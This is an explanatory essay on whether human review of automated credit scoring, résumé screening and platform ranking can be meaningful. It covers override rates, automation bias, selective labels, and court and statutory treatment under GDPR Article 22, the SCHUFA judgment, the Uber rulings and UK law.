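# Whether human review of automated decisions in credit, hiring and ranking can be meaningful

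## How automated scores and human reviewers are combined

In human review of automated decisions, a person examines a case that a computer system has already scored, filtered or ranked. Banks do this with loan applications, employers with job applications, and online platforms with the sellers, products and posts that appear in their search results and feeds. The reviewer may examine the case before the decision takes effect or only afterwards, when somebody complains. The earlier scoring can leave the reviewer with a full file and the decision still to make, or with a short list that already excludes most of the candidates.

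Organisations often present human review as a safeguard against machine error. *Humanwashing* (2026) counts the promise of a "human in the loop" among AI developers' most popular assurances, and objects that few people examine what the human actually does. Organisations also have a legal reason to involve people, because European data protection rules restrict solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) note in *Crediting Humans* that this has led organisations to include people in automated processes as a formality.

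### The stages of a scored decision

A credit card application shows the whole sequence of automated scoring and human review. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises many US banks, and its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, covers most of the steps.

To apply for credit, a person fills in a form, and the bank obtains a credit report, a record of past borrowing that credit bureaus compile from information lenders give them. Selection may begin earlier. The FDIC notes that removing people from a mailing list for credit card offers can count as a first stage of the approval process, and some of those people will never apply.

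A scoring model then turns the data into a number. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes a simple version in which each answer earns points (more for ten years with the same employer than for one) and the points add up to the score. Developers set the points by comparing past customers who repaid with those who did not. The score ranks applicants by risk. To turn that ranking into a probability of default, the bank has to compare scores with its own losses.

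A bank's managers choose a cut-off, the score below which an application fails. They weigh the revenue from approving more people against the losses from those extra approvals. This balance can change, so the same applicant can pass one year and fail the next with no change in her finances. Software may approve everyone above a certain score, decline everyone below another, and send the range in between, called the referral band, to a credit analyst. A bank that uses two scores has a similar middle group, made up of applicants who pass one cut-off and fail the other.

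The analyst reads the file, perhaps telephones the applicant, and may pick up soft information, meaning facts that are hard to record as data, such as the reason for a missed payment. A decision that differs from the system's output is an override. Bankers call it a low-side override when the analyst approves someone who fell short of the system's criteria, and a high-side override when the analyst refuses someone who met them. The bank then notifies the applicant, who can ask it to reconsider a refusal. If the software declined the applicant outright, this appeal may be the first time anyone at the bank reads the application.

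Job applications go through the same stages in a looser form. The candidate uploads a résumé and answers a few screening questions, software extracts the work history and compares it with the job description, and the recruiter receives a list in order of score. The recruiter reads from the top until there are enough people to interview. That stopping point becomes the cut-off, even if the employer never chose a minimum score. The candidate in 150th place is passed over without anyone reading her résumé or deciding to reject her. She may get a standard email or hear nothing, and an appeal, if the employer offers one, reaches somebody who has probably filled the post.

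An online marketplace collects data on a product listing's price, sales, ratings and clicks, scores the listing afresh for each search, and shows the results in order, so there is no single moment of decision. The platform may also demote the listing, lowering its position or visibility without removing it. It sends the listing to a human reviewer only when something sets it apart, such as a fraud alert or a customer's report. Unless the platform notifies the seller, she has to infer a demotion from falling sales, and her complaint may prompt the first human review.

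### Three places for a reviewer

A reviewer can be placed at any of three points in this sequence. In the most demanding arrangement, a person reviews every case before the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, describes this person as a necessary part of the process, unlike an overseer who can step in but need not. This looks like the strongest form of control because no case can proceed without the reviewer. It is also the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. A reviewer with 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

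Reviewing only the referral band saves most of that labour and directs the rest to applicants for whom the score is least decisive. This works well for mistakes near the cut-off, but not for errors that move a score far from it. If a credit report contains a stranger's bankruptcy, for example, the wrong entry may push the applicant's score far below the band, where the software declines her as a clear case without human review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, makes the general point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that it is a mistake to assume systems will hand unusual cases over to people, because the systems are often poor at detecting the limits of their own competence.

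Review after a complaint includes the affected person's own account of what went wrong, which the other two arrangements can lack. But it happens only if that person knows about the decision, suspects an error and has the patience to pursue it. It may also come too late to help a loan applicant whose flat has already gone to another buyer.

Organisations can combine these arrangements. For example, a bank that refers its middle scores to analysts will normally hear complaints as well. Some organisations also appoint a supervisor to watch totals and trends without opening individual files. The supervisor can discover that a model has begun to refuse too many people, but will be late to see the harm to any one of them.

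### What people want from review

Those who call for human review do not all want the same thing from it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a person in an automated process. Applied to credit, hiring and ranking, the list looks like this:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
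| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit a general rule to one case, or counter bias | An analyst notices that a debt belongs to someone with the same name |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Recruiters read applications themselves after the screening software breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision acceptable | A loan officer explains a refusal |
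| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | A rejected candidate puts her case to a human being |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | A named manager signs the refusals |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has addressed the risks of automation | A platform points a regulator to its review team |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A moderator must approve each demotion |
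| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | A lender retains its underwriters |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A branch adviser enters the applicant's figures |

One reviewer may fill several of these roles at once, but each role requires different powers. Crootof and colleagues point out that a reviewer who is meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is meant to justify a decision needs insight into how the system reached it, but no power to alter it. One who is there to take the blame only needs to be present, and is a "liability sponge", held responsible for outcomes she could not control. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in the loop are stand-ins. They want lawmakers to state which role they intend, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewer has succeeded.

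When the purpose of human review is to show applicants respect, it is harder to define the reviewer's job. A strong version of the argument holds that a decision is more humane simply because a human makes it. A weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, holds that a human reviewer matters because she can consider individual circumstances and give the applicant a chance to respond. A courteous clerk with no power over the decision might satisfy the strong version, but the weaker one requires a reviewer who can act on what she hears.

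Züger and colleagues would add the role of handling special cases that the system cannot represent. One of their interviewees in German banking described a man whose severance pay would comfortably cover the ten months until his pension began, but who counted in the system as having no income. In such a case the reviewer takes into account a fact that the system had no field for, which is not quite correction, because the system may have processed every entry properly.

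### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can defeat any of these purposes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of military cadets, describes two forms. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a recruiter passes over a strong candidate whom the software did not flag. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as when a recruiter turns someone down on a score that the résumé in front of her contradicts.

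Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is the tendency to disregard a system's output even when following it would give better results. Rejecting a bad score is part of an analyst's job and doesn't count as algorithm aversion, because following that score would not give better results. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err, and cites later work in which people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm once they could adjust its output, even slightly.

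In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers knew the right answer, so they could distinguish participants who followed wrong advice from those who rejected right advice. This is seldom possible in everyday review, because nobody knows at the time whether, for example, a loan applicant will repay.

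Both tendencies vary with circumstances. The size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Automation bias may also grow with the quality of the system, so a good model can lead to poor human review. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

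Aversion to AI is weaker on average than its reputation suggests. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, with wide variation by context. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis that covers more than 160 studies by MIT Sloan's account, offers the explanation that people tend to prefer AI where they think it more capable than humans and the task needs no personal treatment. Both analyses concern the public's preferences, so they are better evidence of why applicants might want a human to look at their case than of how professional reviewers behave.

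### Two senses of "meaningful"

Human review can be called meaningful because of the reviewer's position or because of its results. In the first sense, the reviewer must be able to change the outcome and to notice when it should change, which takes formal authority, time, information and an employer who tolerates disagreement. In the second sense, decisions must turn out better with the review than without it. Official language often mixes the two. The EDPS, for example, defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions, carried out by a person with the power and position to monitor the system. It reserves "effective" for oversight that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

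A formal right to override automated decisions does not make human review meaningful, even in the first sense. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had the right to override the classification. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that the advisers had too many clients and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

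A reviewer with every necessary power can still make outcomes worse by acting on prejudice or a bad hunch. Review can also improve results but still leave many errors. Crootof and colleagues recount an audit of a Michigan system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits. The audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made with no human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap.

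### The limits of the override rate

The figure that organisations can most easily produce about their reviewers is the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departed from the system's output. It establishes neither kind of meaningfulness. A little algebra shows why. Consider yes-or-no decisions, and let *e* be the share of cases that the system gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she reverses by mistake. Then:

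override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Review reduces the total number of errors only if *e* × *h* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*. The override rate is the sum of these two quantities, so it does not by itself show which is larger.

Two reviewers with the same override rate can have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose a system decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong, and each reviewer overrides 30 decisions, or 3 per cent. If the first reviewer overrides only wrong decisions, 20 mistakes remain. If the second chooses her 30 at random, on average she will correct one or two errors and reverse 28 or 29 correct decisions, which leaves about 77 mistakes, more than the system made on its own.

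A low override rate is just as ambiguous. The model may need little correction, or the reviewer may be approving whatever it recommends. The reviewer may also see the errors but, like some of the Polish advisers, lack permission to act on them. A high rate can mean a failing model, a reviewer averse to relying on it or, as the FDIC observes, a bank that has just changed systems and does not yet trust the new one. The FDIC also warns lenders that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off, and tells its examiners to check how the overridden loans performed.

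An override rate is fairly easy to interpret on its own only when it is zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on human review in software security, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. That judgment would be too harsh after a handful of cases but is hard to dispute after thousands. Any other override rate has to be compared with the system's own error rate, which lenders and employers can observe only for the people they accept. A bank learns which approved customers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, and the FDIC considers it too expensive to lend to them just to find out. Model developers instead make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved. The number of wrongful rejections, the mistakes that applicants most want a reviewer to catch, is therefore an estimate.

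## How an earlier score can settle a case before anyone reads it

The override rate counts only the cases that a reviewer has opened. It leaves out applicants whom the software declined outright or ranked too low for a reviewer to reach. A bank or employer can therefore have excellent reviewers and still leave most of its wrongful rejections unexamined. This follows from the order of the steps, however good the scoring model is and however alert the reviewers are. Binns (2019), in *Explaining algorithms and automation*, a guide for lawyers, writes that upstream automation may fetter downstream discretion. An earlier automated step can keep files from the reviewer, or it can limit what she knows and can do about the files that reach her.

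### Who gets read

If a bank sets its cut-off at 600, it will refuse an applicant with 599 before any analyst reads her file, so more skilful analysts would make no difference to her. She is almost exactly as good a risk as an applicant with 600.

Many processes have several filters in a row. Suppose an eligibility question, a program that extracts work histories and a scoring model each drop 10 per cent of the suitable people who reach them. The share left after all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. Together they remove more than a quarter of the suitable applicants before the recruiter opens her list, though no single filter looks severe.

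A ranked list can also settle a case before anyone reads it, even without a pass mark. A recruiter who reads 25 résumés an hour and has four hours will read 100. If 90 people apply, she reads them all, but if 900 apply, she never reads the 800 ranked lowest. Whether she reads a particular résumé therefore depends on its score, the number of other applicants and how much time she has. Near the point where she stops, a meaningless difference in score can decide whether a résumé is read, because the candidates in 100th and 101st place may be a fraction of a point apart.

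The State Chancellery of Saxony, in Germany, planned to use software to rank job applicants on preset criteria, according to the 2019 annual report of the state's data protection authority. The ranking alone would have determined who got an interview, so interviewers could have used their own judgement only on the applicants the software had selected.

Software can also determine which person handles a case, or whether any person does. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, used a "streaming" tool that placed visa applicants at one of three risk levels, based partly on nationality. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) recounts that the level determined how closely officers examined the application. When two organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications,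 not to decide them". It stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

Software that allocates cases to reviewers can change the result even when a person decides every case. Suppose one team has thirty minutes for each file and catches 80 per cent of the errors, while another has five minutes and catches 30 per cent. An applicant with an error in her file is much more likely to have it caught if the software sends her to the first team. Binns writes that the algorithmic step determines the "type and quality of human judgement".

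Being sent to a person does not always help an applicant. An officer who examines a visa application more closely has more chances to find a reason to refuse it, and a credit analyst can turn down someone the software would have approved.

### What the reviewer sees and can still change

A file that does reach a reviewer may contain only the score and the data behind it. If she sees only the score, she has no grounds for disagreeing with it. If she also sees the data, she can correct an obvious slip or weigh the same facts differently, but she can't discover a fact that nobody recorded. The software classed the German bank customer with ten months of severance pay as having no income, and a reviewer would have had to ask him to learn otherwise. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises in *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*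 that a reviewer should consider the original facts together with any further evidence the person can provide.

Scores bought from another company are harder still to question. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes how SCHUFA, Germany's major credit bureau, cited trade secrets when it refused to disclose the detailed factors and weightings behind its scores. The dispute led to a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that such a score can itself be an automated decision. A bank analyst may be able to read the underlying credit report and notice a debt that belongs to someone else. But without the weightings she can't tell how much the debt lowered the score, or whether the applicant would have passed without it. The bureau would have to correct its record and recalculate the score. If several banks buy the same score, the error affects the applicant at each of them.

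Software may also have fixed the terms of an offer before a reviewer decides whether to approve it. On a £10,000 loan over five years, the borrower pays about £203 a month at 8 per cent interest and about £294 at 25 per cent. If a pricing model has set the higher rate, an analyst may correctly conclude that the applicant cannot afford the repayments. An analyst who cannot change the rate can then only refuse the loan, even if the applicant could have managed the repayments at 8 per cent.

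Mireille Hildebrandt, in a 2022 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the related example of estimates of a person's "willingness to pay". These may inform human decisions on insurance, housing, credit and recruitment, but they escape the legal restrictions on automated decisions because a human takes the final step. On a platform, delay can similarly limit what a reviewer can do. A moderator who lifts a demotion can restore a post to its old position, but can't recover the readers it missed while it was demoted.

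### The missing outcomes of rejected people

Rejecting an applicant also removes the evidence that would show whether the rejection was a mistake, so lenders and employers can only estimate their wrongful rejections. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a "label" being the outcome a machine-learning model learns to predict. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem's formal treatment in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers had long known of a similar problem, verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong because only selected patients receive the definitive examination. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists many other fields where the selective labels problem arises, including hiring, credit repayment and social media moderation.

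The notation in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the difficulty precise. Let *X* be the data in a loan application, let *Y* be 1 if the borrower repays, and let *D* be 1 if the bank decides to lend. The bank wants to know

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*),

the probability that a person with those data repays. Its records tell it

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1),

the probability that such a person repays given that somebody chose to lend to her.

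The repayment rate in a bank's records can differ greatly from the true rate among all applicants. Suppose 1,000 past applicants had been in their jobs for less than a year, and loan officers approved only the 100 who could show savings, which the bank never recorded. If 95 of the 100 repaid, the records show a repayment rate of 95 per cent for people new to their jobs. If 630 of the other 900 would also have repaid, the true rate for the whole group is 72.5 per cent. A model trained on these records will be too generous to such applicants. It would be too harsh if the officers had chosen applicants who were less likely to repay than the rest. If the bank never lent to a group, its records contain no repayment data for that group.

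*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that the problem is more serious when past decisions relied on factors missing from the data, as human decisions often do. Using such soft information is one of the main reasons to have a reviewer, but if she leaves no record of it, her decisions distort the data developers use to build the next model.

A bank can't discover the problem by testing its model on its own customers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresent both accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. Without further assumptions, the bank may be able to narrow the repayment rate for all applicants only to a wide range. If it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay, the share of all 1,000 who would have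 repaid is between 57 per cent, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and 97 per cent, if all of them would have.

Statisticians can narrow such a range by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results from two. Among people with the same recorded data, selection must be unrelated to the outcome ("missing at random"), and every kind of person must have some chance of selection ("overlap"). Everyday lending often violates both. A loan officer who acts on unrecorded soft information breaks the missing-at-random assumption, and a strict cut-off breaks overlap because nobody below it gets a loan.

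*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses differences between decision-makers. One officer may approve a person whom another would refuse, so the outcomes of the lenient officer's customers give some information about the people the strict officer rejects. The method has less variation to learn from when every officer has to follow the same score and cut-off.

The missing outcomes affect reviewers too. An analyst may well hear about it when a borrower she approved defaults, but she won't find out that an applicant she left rejected would have repaid. She therefore gets little practice in recognising where the score is too harsh, and has some reason to grow cautious.

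### How many wrongful rejections review can rescue

The effect of later review on wrongful rejections is the product of three quantities:

share of wrongful rejections rescued = share opened × chance the error is recognised × chance the correction stands

The last term accounts for cases where a manager overrules the reviewer or the job has gone to someone else in the meantime. Because the terms are multiplied together, a very low value for any one of them keeps the result low, even if the others are high.

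In an invented example, an employer receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them from suitable people. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 200, which include 70 of the suitable candidates, leaving 30 among the other 800. A reviewer then opens 40 of those 800 files at random, which contain 1.5 suitable people on average. If she recognises 60 per cent of the suitable people she sees and 90 per cent of her corrections stand, she rescues an average of about 0.8 suitable people (1.5 × 0.6 × 0.9). If she opened all 800 files, she would rescue about 16 (30 × 0.6 × 0.9).

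| Review of the 800 (invented figures) | Share opened | Errors recognised | Corrections that stand | Average number rescued, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 files at random | 5% | 60% | 90% | 0.8 |
| 40 files at random, perfect reviewer | 5% | 100% | 100% | 1.5 |
| 80 files at random | 10% | 60% | 90% | 1.6 |
| All 800 files | 100% | 60% | 90% | 16.2 |
| All 800 files, read in a hurry | 100% | 20% | 90% | 5.4 |

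An ordinary reviewer who reads 80 files does slightly better than a perfect one who reads 40. With only 40 files, the ordinary reviewer would have a more than 40 per cent chance of rescuing nobody. Reading all 800 files would probably leave her less time for each, but her recognition rate would have to fall from 60 per cent to 3 per cent before she rescued as few people as she would from 40.

The reviewer does not have to choose files at random. Strictly, "share opened" means the share of wrongful rejections that she opens, which equals the share of files she opens only on average, and only if she chooses at random. If she took the 40 candidates just below 200th place and six of them were suitable, she would rescue about three. She would still miss a suitable candidate whom the software had ranked 900th. Complaints can lead her to wrongful rejections if suitable people complain more than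 others, but can lead her away from them if the people the software misjudges are the least likely to complain.

The formula leaves out unsuitable candidates whom the reviewer wrongly passes. The 800 files include 770 from unsuitable candidates. If she wrongly passes 5 per cent of these and, again, 90 per cent of her changes stand, about 35 unsuitable people go through, more than twice the number of suitable people rescued. An employer might lose 35 hours on interviews, which may be worthwhile for 16 good candidates, but the equivalent for a lender would be 35 bad loans.

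### Whose judgement a cut-off contains

A defender of automated screening might reply that it already involves human judgement, because managers chose the cut-off and the software applies it, much as a speed camera applies a limit that people set. This argument has some merit. A cut-off that managers have debated carefully may reflect more thought than a hurried reading of 800 files, and it treats people with the same score alike. A regulator also has somebody to hold responsible.

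But the managers made a judgement about a class of applicants, usually before this one had applied. They could not have considered her severance pay or the stranger's debt on her credit report, because they did not know about either. They also chose only the cutoff score. The model's weights determine who falls below it, and somebody else may have set those. Mike cites the legal scholar Hubková, who argues that programmers' choices contain legal judgements that the officials using the system cannot see. In a ranked list, there may be no chosen cutoff at all.

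A Finnish case is a good test of the argument because people clearly set the rule. The lender Svea Ekonomi automatically excluded credit applicants using an age threshold. Mike reports that in 2019 Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman nevertheless treated the exclusion as a solely automated decision, and noted that age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay. One regulator's decision does not settle the law for all of Europe, but the reasoning seems right. The managers who chose the cut-off are accountable for an applicant's refusal, but their choosing it does not mean that anyone has considered her circumstances.

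The objection that people exclude applicants too is harder to answer. A recruiter with 1,000 applications on paper would also have read some and put the rest aside, and the rescue formula applies to her unread pile as well as to the software's. She might well miss more suitable people. If she read the first 200 applications to arrive, and arrival order was unrelated to merit, she would find about 20 of the 100 suitable people and miss 80, whereas the software in the example missed 30. Human decisions also leave outcomes unknown. The main example in the 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues was bail, where nobody can observe what a defendant detained by a judge would have done if released. Software can at least keep a list of the people it excluded, which an auditor can examine later.

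When employers share a score, its mistakes repeat in a way that those of separate recruiters may not. Suppose a suitable candidate applies to five employers, each of which reads a random fifth of its applications. The chance that at least one of them reads hers is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If all five use the same software and it always ranks her too low to be read, the chance is zero. The difference is smaller in practice, because recruiters do not read at random, and a prejudice that they share will repeatedly exclude the same people. Automated exclusion may therefore be better or worse than manual exclusion, depending on the errors of each. Even where it is better, an organisation cannot claim that its human reviewers protect people whose files they never open.

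### Which step is the decision

In European law, much depends on where in the sequence the decision falls. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions only if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how the article applies to processes with several stages and identifies five complications. In the abstract of a talk on this work at CIPIL, a law research centre at Cambridge, Binns says the ambiguities would remain even with comprehensive definitions of "meaningful human input" and "significance". All five complications can arise in lending, hiring and ranking.

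A process may have adequate human input overall but none for some of the people it affects. A bank that refers 40 per cent of applications to analysts can truthfully say that its process involves a great deal of human judgement, even though its software alone refuses the lowest-scoring quarter. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement* describes the same split among employers, where a manager may weigh one candidate's answers and reject another in the same round with a click.

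It may be unclear which step counts as the decision. A credit bureau calculates a score, a bank's software compares it with a cut-off, and an employee signs the refusal. Sometimes people act first, as when three interviewers give marks and software combines them to select the winner. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue that a score or ranking can be a decision in its own right, even when a person makes another decision afterwards. They argue that this would not make the word "solely" in Article 22 superfluous, because a decision with human input would still fall outside the article, though an automated decision that came before it might fall inside.

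On this reading, a court would ask how strongly the automated step affected the person, rather than how meaningful the human contribution was. The less the human had contributed, the larger that effect would be. The court would therefore avoid the difficult question of what the reviewer was thinking. Many more scores and rankings would also count as decisions, and an organisation might have to justify and explain each one.

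Whether a decision is significant may depend on what could have happened to a person or on what did happen. Suppose a marketplace runs a fraud model on all 10,000 of its sellers every night and suspends five. The nightly check is a significant decision about all 10,000 if potential effects count, but about only five if the effects must be realised. In the second case, the platform can't tell which sellers the law protects until the check is over. Mike Instead looks at whether the system changes a person's standing. Being passed over for a single transaction is not significant enough, but a flag or demotion that affects her future opportunities is.

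Automation at an early stage can rule out an outcome even when people have real input later. The recruiter in the invented example may read her 200 résumés very carefully, but that doesn't help the 30 suitable people ranked below them.

Finally, attention to the last step can distract from the earlier ones. Hildebrandt considers this perhaps the most significant of the five complications, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices open to the person who decides at the end. An inspector who looked only at the analyst's refusal of the 25 per cent loan would find that the analyst had checked the applicant's income and done the sums correctly, and might never ask who or what had set the price. Mike proposes judging automated steps by their cumulative effect, so that a company cannot avoid the rules by dividing one decision into several small ones. Binns and Veale are less hopeful,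 and expect courts and regulators to have difficulty reaching clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases.

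## What courts, statutes and regulators count as meaningful review

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR for the first time. It ruled on which step counts as the decision.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions with significant effects only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

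Human involvement can therefore matter at two points under Article 22. The article does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, and otherwise a person must be available afterwards to those who ask. Article 22 does not define either kind of involvement, so regulators have supplied the detail. The EU's data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The UK regulator, the ICO, has added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation and must not routinely apply it.

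The SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), arose after a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, because of negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the weightings secret and said that its business customers made the actual lending decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She sued, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

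The Court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that somebody will repay. SCHUFA's software produced that probability automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

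The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the bank would generally not have known how the score was calculated.

Scoring of this kind is therefore prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies. German law regulated the use of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether this authorised calculating them.

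Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the result depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave. A bureau whose customers treat its score as one item among several might fall outside Article 22. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Its test also measures how much the score influences the outcome, which is weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the score. An analyst who studies every file and nearly always agrees with a good score would get the same result on this test as one who signs without reading. That did not matter for OQ, because her claim was against SCHUFA, but a bank learns little from the judgment about what its own analysts have to do.

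In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would list the situations in which organisations may take solely automated decisions, whereas the current text begins with a right not to be subject to them. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the same decision. The proposal does not define human involvement, and it will change the law only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

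### What the Amsterdam court found lacking

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to assess the reviewers. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had asked for information about the systems that managed their work, and the court gave three rulings on 4 April 2023. One covered how Uber matched drivers to passengers, set fares and calculated ratings. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises another, which covered Ola's "fraud probability score", earnings profiles and allocation of trips. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions.

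The third ruling was about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The lower court accepted this, but the appeal court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers).

The court wanted evidence that a reviewer's contact with a driver could affect the result. According to a WageIndicator summary, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's Risk team contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. A list of employees who had clicked "approve" would not have provided that evidence.

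The drivers won access to information, not the return of their accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers, while the fourth had not shown enough. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the court also rejected trade secrecy as a ground for withholding information needed to explain the decisions.

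The ruling does not bind courts outside the Netherlands, and it depended on what Uber failed to prove. A company with the same review process but fuller records might have had a better chance. Still, the court examined more than whether employees were present, which the SCHUFA judgment did not have to do. The Digital Services Act and the Platform Work Directive, EU rules written for platforms, add their own review duties.

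### The UK's definition

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, and those that rely on one particular legal basis for using personal data. Article 22C permits the rest but requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

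Article 22D lets a government minister declare, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully. A future government could therefore rule that a manager's approval of a shortlist is enough, or that it never is, without amending Article 22A.

Section 80 also contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a human being no opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never opened the file. Parliament evidently could have let token review suffice for lenders and employers too, but it set them a stricter test.

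The Act does not say what makes involvement meaningful. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), offers criteria. The reviewer should look at the decision while the outcome can still change, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and take the relevant data into account. These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are insufficient because they leave some decisions without human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

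In one of the draft's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness. A human resources manager reviews the data and chooses to issue a warning, so her involvement is meaningful. In another example, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit. That decision is solely automated because nobody looks at a case unless the customer objects. People who design the system or enter the data do not count as involved.

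The ICO's draft distinguishes software that evaluates personal information from software that merely applies a decision the business has already made, such as which payment cards to accept. This distinction may cause trouble, because a lender with a fixed age limit could also say that it made the decision itself. Yet Finland's regulator treated Svea Ekonomi's age threshold as a solely automated decision. Software that calculates a credit score clearly evaluates personal information, but it is less obvious that software comparing a date of birth with a limit does.

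The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets nearly the same standard for reviews after a decision. The organisation has a month to respond and may take two more in complex cases. The ICO uses "human involvement" for review before a decision, which can take the decision outside the ADM rules, and "human intervention" for review after a solely automated decision. A good appeals process therefore does not change the legal category of the original refusal.

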